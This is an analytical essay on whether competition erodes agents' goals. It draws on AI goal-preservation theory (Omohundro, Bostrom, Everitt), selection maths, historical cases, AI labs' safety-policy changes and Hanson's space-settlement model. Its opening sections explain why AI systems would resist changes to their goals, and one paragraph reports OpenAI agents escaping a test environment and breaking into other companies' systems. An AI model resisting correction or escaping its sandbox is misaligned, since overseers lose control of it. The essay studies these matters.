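# Competition between agents as a threat to their goals, and whether world control removes it

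## What goal stability means and how rivals could threaten it

An agent has goal stability if it and any successors it creates keep pursuing the same final goals. An agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, which can include a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. A successor is any later agent to which the first agent passes power, such as a copy, a modified version of itself, a delegate or a new design.

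An agent alone in the world has little reason to change its goals. In a multipolar world, where there are several independent powers and none can overrule the rest, an agent may have to grow, fight and bargain as well as its rivals do, and some goals may make that harder. One proposed remedy is for a single agent or coalition to control the world, so that no rival could put it under that pressure. Whether this drastic remedy would work, and whether a milder one would be enough, depends on exactly what competition threatens.

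### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation or a suggestion from an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work to destroy books. Judged by its current goal, that is about the worst future it could face, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

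In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this goal-content integrity and applies it only to final goals. An agent should drop a subgoal whenever it learns of a better way to reach its final goal, so the book-lover may well stop buying paper and start scanning. Bostrom adds that for software that can copy itself or switch bodies, keeping the same goals may matter more than keeping any particular body running. Goal stability therefore also covers an agent's successors.

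Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. In one version of their model every action has two parts: a move in the world, and a choice of the utility function that will govern the next move. What the agent does then depends on how it scores its options. Take a chess program that scores each future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. Its best move is to install a function that returns the top score whatever happens on the board, after which it need never win again. A program that overlooks how a rewrite would alter its later moves is indifferent between rewriting itself and not, and could wreck itself by accident. To keep its goals, a program has to foresee how its later self would play and judge the results by the utility function it has now:

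value of an action = E[u(step 1) + γ·u(step 2) + γ²·u(step 3) + …]

Here u is the present utility function at every step, E is the average over possible futures weighted by their probability, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later steps. Installing the always-content function scores badly in this sum because the program would then lose chess games. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that starts out optimal by this measure makes only harmless changes to itself along the path it actually follows.

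Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent reasons badly about means only when it fails to take the means to a goal it has. Someone who drops a goal on Monday and neglects it on Tuesday no longer has the goal on Tuesday, and so never fails in this way. One reply, in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, places the failure on Monday. In its example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, but the job takes two days, and she will lose the wish overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall blue, and she chooses something that guarantees it will not be.

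The reply looks right for anyone who cares now about how the wall ends up. But a designer could presumably build an agent that lacks this care, and being good at finding means would not give the agent that care. Southan grants that there may be other reasons to expect agents to keep their goals. So the argument covers only agents that judge the future by their present goals. Those are also the agents with something to lose from a rival who would change their goals.

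### What the argument leaves out

The argument establishes what an agent wants. It leaves open what its rivals will let it have.

The gap is visible in the theorem's assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes cannot depend on how it has modified itself, so nothing in its surroundings can react to its choice of utility function. They also set aside the possibility that somebody else changes the agent's goals. These simplifications are reasonable in a paper about self-modification, but they exclude most of what a rival could do. A rival that can read an agent's goals may respond to them by refusing to trade, attacking or offering terms, so the agent has to weigh the consequences of having those goals. Bostrom lists situations in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals, some of them because of how others would respond, and he concedes that other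 powerful agents complicate the picture in ways nobody yet fully understands. A rival that cannot see the agent's goals can still threaten them by growing faster than the agent.

### Four effects of competition

Competition can affect an agent in four different ways, and people often conflate them when arguing about the subject. For example, the book-lover might now be surrounded by rivals who want its money and land.

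1. It keeps its goals and changes its conduct. It closes the reading rooms and spends the savings on guards.
2. It rewrites its goals. It comes to want growth for its own sake, and books less or not at all.
3. It hands power to a successor with other goals, say a manager who cares only about market share.
4. It keeps its goals and loses its share of the world. It still loves books, and looks after one shelf of them.

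Only the rewrite and the handover break goal stability. That does not make the other two harmless.

Any sensible agent changes its conduct under pressure, and if the pressure passes, the reading rooms reopen. The change becomes a problem if the pressure never passes. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers a long struggle between ruthlessly efficient agents and eudaimonic ones (he spells it "eudaemonic"), which spend some resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as happy lives. He writes that some eudaimonic agents might survive, but they would lose their inclinations or have to suppress them forever. An agent that suppresses its inclinations forever has stable goals but never acts on them.

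A rational agent normally has reason to refuse changes to its goals, but it can accept them when refusing would leave it worse off by those same goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) calls the utility function the most precious part of a system, but allows that a system beaten in war would accept a rewrite that preserved some of its original goals if the alternative were complete destruction. A very poor system might accept payment for wanting to promote a marketer's products. The same reasoning that leads a secure agent to keep its goals can lead a threatened one to give up half of them, if keeping the other half is more than it would otherwise get.

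In a formal model, handing power to a successor is much the same as changing one's own goals, because an agent that chooses its future utility function is in effect choosing the future decision-maker. In practice, the two differ because the original agent may survive alongside its successor, with its goals unchanged but no longer in control.

The remaining threat is a loss of share. Bostrom distinguishes two ways one kind of agent can outcompete another. The losers may run out of resources and die out, as species do, or they may last indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. He doubts that agents in the second position could avoid expropriation forever. Even if they could, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because others would be using up resources that might have gone to better purposes. How much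 the loss matters to an agent depends on its goal. An agent that wants only one shelf of books loses nothing, but one that wants as many happy lives as the universe can hold loses nearly everything, even though its goal hasn't changed.

### The arithmetic of selection

Shares of the world shift through selection, a change in the mix of agents or goals because some kinds survive, grow or get copied faster than others. The mathematics is simple enough to do on a pocket calculator. Suppose two types of agent, A and B, each multiply their resources by a fixed growth factor every round. The odds between them (A's resources divided by B's) then change by the same ratio each time:

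odds after t rounds = starting odds × (A's growth factor ÷ B's growth factor)^t

Biologists use this formula for competing microbes. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution*, for instance, applies it to two strains of a bacterium that lives inside fruit-fly cells.

Let A start with 1% of all resources, which is odds of 1 to 99, and let its growth factor be 1% larger than B's. To hold 99% it has to turn those odds into 99 to 1, an improvement of 99 × 99 = 9,801 times. Since 1.01 multiplied by itself 924 times is a little over 9,801, the takeover needs about 924 rounds. After 100 rounds, however, A's odds have improved only 2.7 times, and it holds about 2.7% of resources. Other advantages give very different pictures:

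| A's advantage per round | A's share after 100 rounds | Rounds to reach 50% | Rounds to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 4,598 | 9,195 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 462 | 924 |
| 10% | 99.3% | 49 | 97 |

The threat from ruthless agents therefore depends on how large their edge is and how long the contest lasts. If each round is a human generation of 25 years, 924 rounds take about 23,000 years, and much could happen in that time to change the outcome. For software that copies itself, a round might last a day, and 924 rounds would then take about two and a half years.

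A slow start can mislead observers into thinking that nothing is changing. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual-based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* notes that a favoured gene usually starts out rare and spends most of its rise at low frequency. Similarly, a type with a 1% advantage that begins with a millionth of the world's resources needs about 927 rounds to reach 1%.

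B's share of resources can fall while its total grows. If B grows by 2% a round, it has about seven times its original resources after 100 rounds, even if A grows faster. B might not notice any threat until no unclaimed resources are left and one can grow only at the other's expense.

All this assumes that the advantage stays the same as A spreads, which the malaria paper describes as an important assumption. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* likewise equates the strength of selection with the difference between two growth rates only when crowding does not affect the competition and the types do not interact. Agents with goals interact constantly by trading, forming alliances, passing laws and copying one another's methods, and any of these may shrink or reverse the ratio. If B can match A's growth whenever it needs to, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The formula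 shows what a lasting advantage would do, but not whether the advantage will last, which is the hard part and needs other arguments.

### What selection needs

*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out the conditions for selection in the form biologists usually use, which is due to Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, their differences must lead to unequal rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring must tend to inherit whatever made their parents succeed or fail. In practice, selection also needs enough time. It does not strictly require births and deaths. Boudry and Friederich count the unequal growth of empires and human societies as a marginal case of selection.

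Goal stability does not stop selection between agents, and if anything helps it by making goals heritable. If agents pass on their goals without error, their population will shift steadily towards whichever goals go with the fastest growth, even though no agent changes its goals. Bostrom makes a related point that even if eudaimonic agents manage to prevent dangerous mutations among themselves, a few agents bent on multiplying in the original population would spread and eventually dominate. Perfect goal protection keeps an agent's goals from being rewritten and its successors from being disloyal, but it does not stop the agent's share from shrinking as rivals grow faster.

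Foresight can make competition less like natural selection, but it can also bring on the effects of competition sooner. Boudry and Friederich stress that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that a process can meet them to a greater or lesser degree. They argue that the more intelligent planners direct a process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. Breeders of domestic animals can select for docility, and AI developers might do the same, even in a ruthless market. But Bostrom suggests that eudaimonic powers that expected to lose ground might cut back on what they value before any rival had overrun them, so a change that would otherwise take ages could happen almost at once.

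### Singletons and world control

Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, and he holds that only a singleton could curb selection. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton has world control when it can stop any rival from growing into a threat.

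Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, and a human mind that someone has copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. A stable alliance of leading powers would also count. A singleton might even have no government. If all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who hold them would together form an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code whose followers favour one another might also form one, once enough agents had joined that the rest found it in their interest to do the same.

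A singleton could contain a vast number of independent agents with clashing goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could control its actions. It might enforce a few background rules and otherwise go unnoticed.

On Bostrom's definition, an agent is not a singleton if it has a rival within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation could reach it, but several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. A singleton can therefore hold off its rivals by definition. The definition cannot settle whether any real government, machine or alliance could become a singleton and remain one.

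## Farming, Japanese firearms and AI safety pledges: recorded cases of competitive pressure

The four effects of competition are easy to tell apart in the book-lover's case because the example specifies what the book-lover wants. Real people seldom leave a record of what they want for its own sake, and a whole society may not want any one thing. But the records of some episodes show who changed their behavior and who lost power, and occasionally suggest whether anyone's goals changed too.

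### Farmers and foragers

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Farming produces more food than foraging on the same land, so farmers could live in larger groups. Their numbers grew, and when they fought foragers over territory, they tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

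Farming could spread without making anyone's life better. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but they could still crowd foragers out because population growth depends on how many children survive. Settled women could probably have babies at shorter intervals than women who had to carry infants from camp to camp. If births rise by more than deaths, a population grows even while its members get shorter and sicker. Once a valley holds several times as many people as foraging can feed, going back is very hard, because most of them would starve if they all stopped farming.

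The farmers' edge need not have been large. Farming took very roughly 3,000 years to spread from Greece to Britain, or about 120 generations of 25 years. By the formula for shifting shares, a group that starts with 1% of a population reaches 99% in that time if it grows about 8% faster per generation, which is 0.3% a year. Nobody living through it would have noticed a difference that small. (This is only an illustration, since farmers moved into one region after another and did not compete everywhere at once.)

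Farming may have spread because foragers took it up, in which case competition changed their conduct, or because farmers replaced them, in which case the foragers lost their share of the world. Genetic evidence can help show which happened, because people who merely copy their neighbours' farming keep their own ancestry. Assadi relies on a 1991 study in *Nature* by Robert Sokal and colleagues, which compared gene frequencies in living Europeans with the dates at which farming reached each region. The study found that the two were related even after allowing for distance, as one would expect if farmers had spread by migrating and mixing with the locals.

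The genes of living people are a poor guide to events 8,000 years ago, because later migrations reshuffled Europe's genes. Geneticists have since learned to read DNA from ancient bones, and the results mostly support migration in Europe. The first farmers there descended largely from people who had farmed in what is now Turkey, with a little ancestry from local foragers at first and more later. In central Turkey, the first farmers descended mostly from local foragers, so there the locals took up farming themselves. Ancient DNA can show that newcomers left more descendants than locals did, but not whether the main reason was war, disease, marriage or the newcomers' greater numbers.

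The skeletal evidence is also hard to interpret. Many early farmers' skeletons show signs of hardship, including interrupted enamel growth, pitting of the skull that anthropologists link to anaemia, more tooth decay and shorter stature. But the pattern varies by region and crop, and in 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues described what they called the osteological paradox. Bone lesions take time to form, so they appear in people who lived with an infection for years but not in those it killed quickly. More lesions could therefore mean worse health or better survival. Height can mislead too, because migrants may have had genes for being short. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues tried to account for this in 2022 by measuring 167 ancient Europeans whose DNA was also available. The early farmers were nearly 4 cm shorter than expected from their genes, which makes poor nutrition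 or disease the likelier explanation.

Assadi concludes that nobody chose the outcome. Jared Diamond, a popular writer on prehistory, had called farming the worst mistake in human history, and Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one was in a position to make it. Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents. Assadi seems right about the global result. The further claim that most people would probably have rejected farming if they could have chosen is shakier, because it rests largely on health and people also want things like stored food, a permanent house and more children. Households presumably planted their first fields because they expected to gain something. Some foragers in southern Scandinavia lived near farmers for over a thousand years before farming took hold there, so a group could resist farming for a long time, at least on a coast with plenty of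 fish.

We can't learn from bones whether farming changed people's goals. A forager who took up farming may have wanted the same thing her grandmother wanted, which was to feed her children. Perhaps people who inherited fields came to value land and rank in ways that foragers hadn't, which would be a change of goals across generations. That's plausible, but the evidence for farming's spread doesn't test it. The case does establish that competition can change how nearly everyone lives without anybody wanting the result and without anybody's final goals having to change first.

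### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is a better test than farming of what people do when competition eases, because it largely shut out foreign rivals for more than two centuries and then faced them again. The foragers never had such a break from competition.

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and within a few decades rival warlords were fielding thousands of gunners. A warlord who disliked guns had little choice but to adopt them. The Tokugawa family eventually won, and its heads ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603. In the 1630s the shoguns forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. They still allowed limited trade with the Dutch and Chinese at Nagasaki, and some contact through Korea and the Ryukyu Islands.

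The American essayist Noel Perrin made the next part of the story famous in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. By his account, the shogunate required gunmakers to have its licence and then ordered fewer and fewer guns, and the samurai (the hereditary warrior class) went back to the sword, which they had always found nobler. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind, and wanted to show that a country can choose to abandon an effective weapon.

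Historians of Japan seriously doubt this. David Howell's 2009 article *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* describes a countryside with plenty of guns. Farmers used them to scare off or shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops, and officials registered and licensed the guns without getting rid of them. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and schools of gunnery went on teaching. Villagers who rose in protest generally left their guns at home, which suggests restraint rather than a shortage of guns.

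Japan kept its guns, but it gave up large-scale war for two centuries and so lost most of its reason to improve them. Japanese gunners in 1800 still mostly used matchlocks, a design that European armies had dropped about a century earlier. The lack of military pressure can explain this even if the samurai never put their love of swords ahead of military advantage. The shogun was strong enough to stop the lords from fighting one another. He made them spend part of their time in his capital, Edo (now Tokyo), and leave their families there as hostages when they went home. No foreign power was both able and willing to invade. Isolation was only part of the explanation, and because domestic and foreign pressure fell at about the same time, this case isn't enough to determine how much each one mattered.

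In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry steamed towards Edo with four American warships and a letter demanding that Japan open its ports. The shogunate began building gun batteries in the bay and lifted its old ban on large ships. It signed a treaty after Perry came back the next year with a bigger fleet, and by 1855 it had Dutch officers teaching naval skills at Nagasaki. News of China's defeats by Britain in the Opium War of 1839–42 had already alarmed officials and prompted some Japanese to start military reforms before Perry came. A Nagasaki gunnery expert named Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western drill near Edo in 1841, and the domain of Saga was casting iron cannon before the American ships arrived.

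Japan's rulers began rearming within a few years of the threat's return. Few resisted to the end, which suggests that the Tokugawa peace had not made them value swords for their own sake, whatever the consequences. But the revival came late, against foreign powers that had never stopped competing with one another, and the shogunate did not survive it. Two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, armed themselves with imported rifles and led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. Their supporters had rallied to the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians", but once in power they kept the emperor, abandoned the plan to expel foreigners and hired foreign instructors. By 1876 the new government, which former samurai dominated, had introduced conscription, ended samurai stipends and banned most people from wearing swords.

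Whether anyone's goals changed depends on which agent we consider. If the agent is Japan and its goal is independence, the goal stayed the same and almost everything else changed to protect it. The Tokugawa family wanted to keep ruling but lost power. The samurai as a class wanted to keep their rank, but later leaders who were samurai themselves abolished it. Some of those leaders may always have cared more about the nation than their rank, and others may have come to do so under pressure. The same episode therefore falls under three different headings depending on the agent, and this problem also arises with companies.

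### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's clause

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised that if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, it would put stricter safeguards in place before going further. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

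On 24 February 2026 the company dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blames a collective action problem in its introduction, meaning that each party does what makes sense for it alone and everyone ends up worse off. The company argues that the danger from AI depends on all the developers together. If one of them stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast everyone moved, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. The company adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

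Anthropic changed its conduct because it feared losing its share of influence, before the loss had occurred. Bostrom expected eudaimonic powers to cut back on what they value in advance in the same way.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which rules out a strong argument that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it's high. The US government had begun to favour competitiveness over safety rules. Some of the safeguards for more powerful models might also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND on protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). RAND judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, can't currently be met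 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

That last reason would apply even without rivals, since a promise to do the impossible before proceeding would stop any company. But a company without competitors could wait until the impossible became possible, and Anthropic argues that it cannot wait that long.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had always let the company relax its rules in response to what others did. In the first version, this applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. They say the 2026 version mainly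 changed the starting point. The old policy began with strict safeguards and let the company loosen them if rivals were lax, whereas the new one begins with lighter safeguards and tightens them if rivals do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead, though the company kept the protections it already had.

Williams and Freund also see a drawback in the old arrangement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. A pledge meant to hold the company to its goal could therefore have given it a motive to deceive itself about the danger. The two came to prefer a weaker but honest promise, although they still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks.

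An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when the company would still hold back. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads with a highly capable model and no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, it will match them, delaying if necessary. If one competitor finds a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. The policy's July revision kept this appendix.

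OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had allowed for a similar adjustment ten months earlier. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, but only after rigorously confirming the facts. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admit the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this clause.

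The conditions do constrain OpenAI, but less than they first appear to. OpenAI would measure the added risk against a world that the careless rival has already made more dangerous, where a second dangerous model adds less risk. Keeping stronger safeguards than the rival is also easy if the rival has almost none. If every company followed this rule, the least careful could lower the standard for the rest, and each of the others could still truthfully say that it was more careful than some rival. However, the rule only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, which does not mean that it has done so.

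### The calls for joint limits

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces in full. The signers write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They add that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

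The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day. Senior executives were among the signatories, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz quotes one count that found signatures from nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for all the leading US developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training or release of a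 model that posed an unacceptable risk. After training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to help build better ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. This last rule targets a loop in which each AI system designs the next faster than people can check the results.

Anthropic also took two steps by itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that when a new model advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable.

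### A changed goal or changed means?

Critics and companies describe these events very differently. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when the new policy came out, many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that safety promises from AI companies are worthless. On this view, the company once put safety ahead of winning, and competition reversed those priorities. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf is also suspicious of the proposed remedy, slowing the AI race. He observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow.

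Amodei answers that Anthropic's strategy has not changed since the company began. It tries to stay near the front, show that careful practices are workable, and use competition for staff and customers to push other companies to copy them. Its goal is to lower risk across the whole industry. The pledge to pause unilaterally was only ever a means to that goal, so it was sensible to drop it once it stopped working.

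Game theory shows why outsiders find it so hard to tell which account is right. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Suppose each of two companies scores 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. A company's best choice then depends on what it scores for racing while its rival slows down. If it scores 4, because it most wants to win, it will race whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If it scores only 2, because it minds the danger more than it values winning, it will race if its rival races but slow down if its rival slows down. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

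As long as everyone is racing, the two kinds of company behave the same way. Both say, correctly, that they can't stop alone. Both would also accept a law that bound everyone, since a payoff of 3 beats 1 in either case. So neither the February policy nor the November proposals can show which kind of company Anthropic is. Karpf's point has the same limit, because a company that wanted to protect its lead and one that wanted to protect the world might both ask for joint limits.

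A leader trying to lock in its position should favour rules that burden those behind it more than itself. A waiting period on the most capable new models seems to do the opposite, since it falls hardest on whoever has them. That is evidence in Anthropic's favour, but only modest evidence until there is an actual bill and the company's lobbyists have tried to influence it.

Sacrifices that a company makes before any law requires them are better evidence, if they are large. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the two steps in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He estimates that the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though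 he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, he expects it to delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says the offer is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

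But these estimates measure how much time the world gains, not how much the company gives up. A company that really believed it would lose its influence by slowing alone would make small sacrifices too. Part of the six-week delay also went to protecting the model from theft, which any business would want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the wider record mixed, with Anthropic sometimes doing the right thing against its near-term interests and sometimes not.

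These episodes show that the claim "no company can slow down alone" is too strong. Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had paused training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems, as Axios reported in July. Neither company collapsed. Competition seems to rule out a long pause, but nobody knows exactly how long a company can pause.

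The best test would be a case in which competition was no longer an excuse, as happened in Japan when the wars stopped. Anthropic describes two such cases in its own appendix, one in which it has a clear lead and one in which its rivals all have strong safeguards. If, in either case, the company delayed a profitable model until it could show that the model was safe, the claim that its goal had not changed would look much stronger. If it instead found reasons why the condition had not quite been met, the critics would have a good case. However, Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a clear lead, and with rivals only a few months behind, it can nearly always say no. Evaluators inside the company could compare what its leaders privately believe about their lead with what they say in public. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, so this evidence may eventually exist.

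A pledge can also help protect a goal from change. An Anthropic board member, quoted by Semafor, described the old policy as a way of tying the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his sailors do to him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People bind themselves like this because they expect to want something different later. If Anthropic's leaders cared as much about safety just after they gave up the pledge as just before, their goal had not changed, but they had lost one of their protections against changing it.

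## The race to settle space

Governments could slow every leading AI company at once by law, because they can inspect and fine companies, but they could not enforce a law on settlers who had left the solar system at half the speed of light and kept going. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out what such settlers would be like after competing with one another for a very long time.

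Hanson wanted to know why astronomers see no aliens. Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that aggressive societies would destroy themselves with their own weapons, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to settle the galaxy. Hanson thought this and similar views about which civilisations would spread were mostly intuition. He looked instead at who would be at the front of a wave of settlement if whoever arrived first got the land.

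### Seeds and oases

In Hanson's model, space is a desert with a few oases, such as stars. A seed, which is a probe that can build a colony out of local materials, lands at an oasis. The colony grows for a while, then builds more seeds and launches them toward oases further out. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. Hanson also assumes that colonies have different goals and are free to pursue them, and that technology has stopped improving.

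The main variables are:

- s, the years a colony spends at an oasis before launching seeds
- x, the distance each seed flies, and v, its speed
- R(s), the resources a colony has after s years, beyond the fixed cost of a launch site
- C, the cost of launching one more seed
- A, the number of seeds that have to set out for one to arrive

A colony can launch R/C seeds, and one in A survives, so the number of seeds it delivers to the next oases is on average

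G = R(s) ÷ (C × A)

One generation lasts T = s + x/v years, if s includes the time a seed takes to stop. A family of colonies therefore advances at an average speed of x/T.

At the very front, every oasis ahead is empty. If the families there doubled each generation (G = 2), one of them could pull ahead of the rest by launching a little earlier or aiming a little further and accepting fewer survivors. Another could then overtake it the same way. This stops only when G has fallen to 1, because a family that gives up any more growth for speed will die out. At a stable front, just one seed from each colony survives on average, and every family moves at the highest average speed that a family can sustain.

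Hanson's equations give that speed, w:

1/w = 1/v + m/g

Here m is the rate at which seeds die per light-year at the end of their flight, and g is the colony's growth rate when it launches. For each light-year the front advances, seeds need time to fly and colonies need time to regrow what the flight destroys. If seeds fly at half the speed of light, 10% of them die per light-year, and colonies grow by 5% a year at launch, then each light-year takes two years of flight and two years of regrowth, so the front moves at a quarter of the speed of light. With hops of 10 light-years, a generation lasts 40 years, and a colony launches about three seeds for every one that lands.

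Suppose one family loves music and spends an extra year at each oasis building a concert hall. By the time the front is 1,000 light-years out, this family is 24 light-years behind it, which is more than two hops, and rivals already hold the good oases. There are then no music lovers at the front, whatever the first settlers wanted, even though nobody has changed their mind about music.

The model also predicts that if seeds die at a constant rate per light-year, colonists stay at their oasis until its growth begins to slow. Launching has overheads, so a colony still growing at full speed does better to wait and aim further, covering more distance for one set of overheads. Hanson infers that settlers with these preferences would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here had slowed, contrary to the historical trend.

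Colonies would also devote enormous resources to making seeds tougher. Suppose a plain seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving its flight. Halving the death rate per light-year raises that chance to its square root, one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. So a colony would use up to a million times as many resources to make a seed with half the death rate of a plain one.

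### What the fire leaves behind

Bad luck makes some families slip back from the front, where they may find that somebody has already settled their target. To model this, Hanson introduces Q, the chance that the oasis is still free, and assumes that each colony follows the plan with the highest value:

value of landing here = G × Q × value of landing at the next oasis

Colonies behind the front wait longer before launching. In a steady wave, each generation is more numerous than the last and keeps chasing the front from further behind.

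Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. Colonists take whatever supports fast growth and ignore the rest. The Sun should shine for about another 5 billion years, but a colony that leaves after 20 years uses almost none of that light. Colonists also won't accept growth below some minimum rate, so they never settle some oases. This interested Hanson because it meant that aliens could have passed through our region long ago and left it looking untouched.

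The title of Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" suggests more than its model shows. Hanson never estimates what fraction of the commons burns, and the equations are compatible with most of it or less than a millionth. The model is more informative about who is left to use the remainder. Stragglers who keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after the front and don't build anything lasting. A slower wave of settlers with other preferences might use what is left, though a second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first one's speed, would have covered only half the volume.

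### The last chance to coordinate

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described the same frontier in prose and also explained how people might prevent it. Hanson claimed only that his assumptions had at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

If a strong central government ensured that all colonists had similar personalities and policed their neighbours and descendants, settlement could be as slow as they all liked. But such a government would have to start early. While the region around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces to overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth and invention slow down, a colonist with a head start has the same technology as the pursuers, and long-range weapons are easy to dodge. After enough different colonists have got far enough away,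 threats and rewards from home no longer reach the frontier. On Hanson's account, settlers would set out at roughly the time growth and invention slow down.

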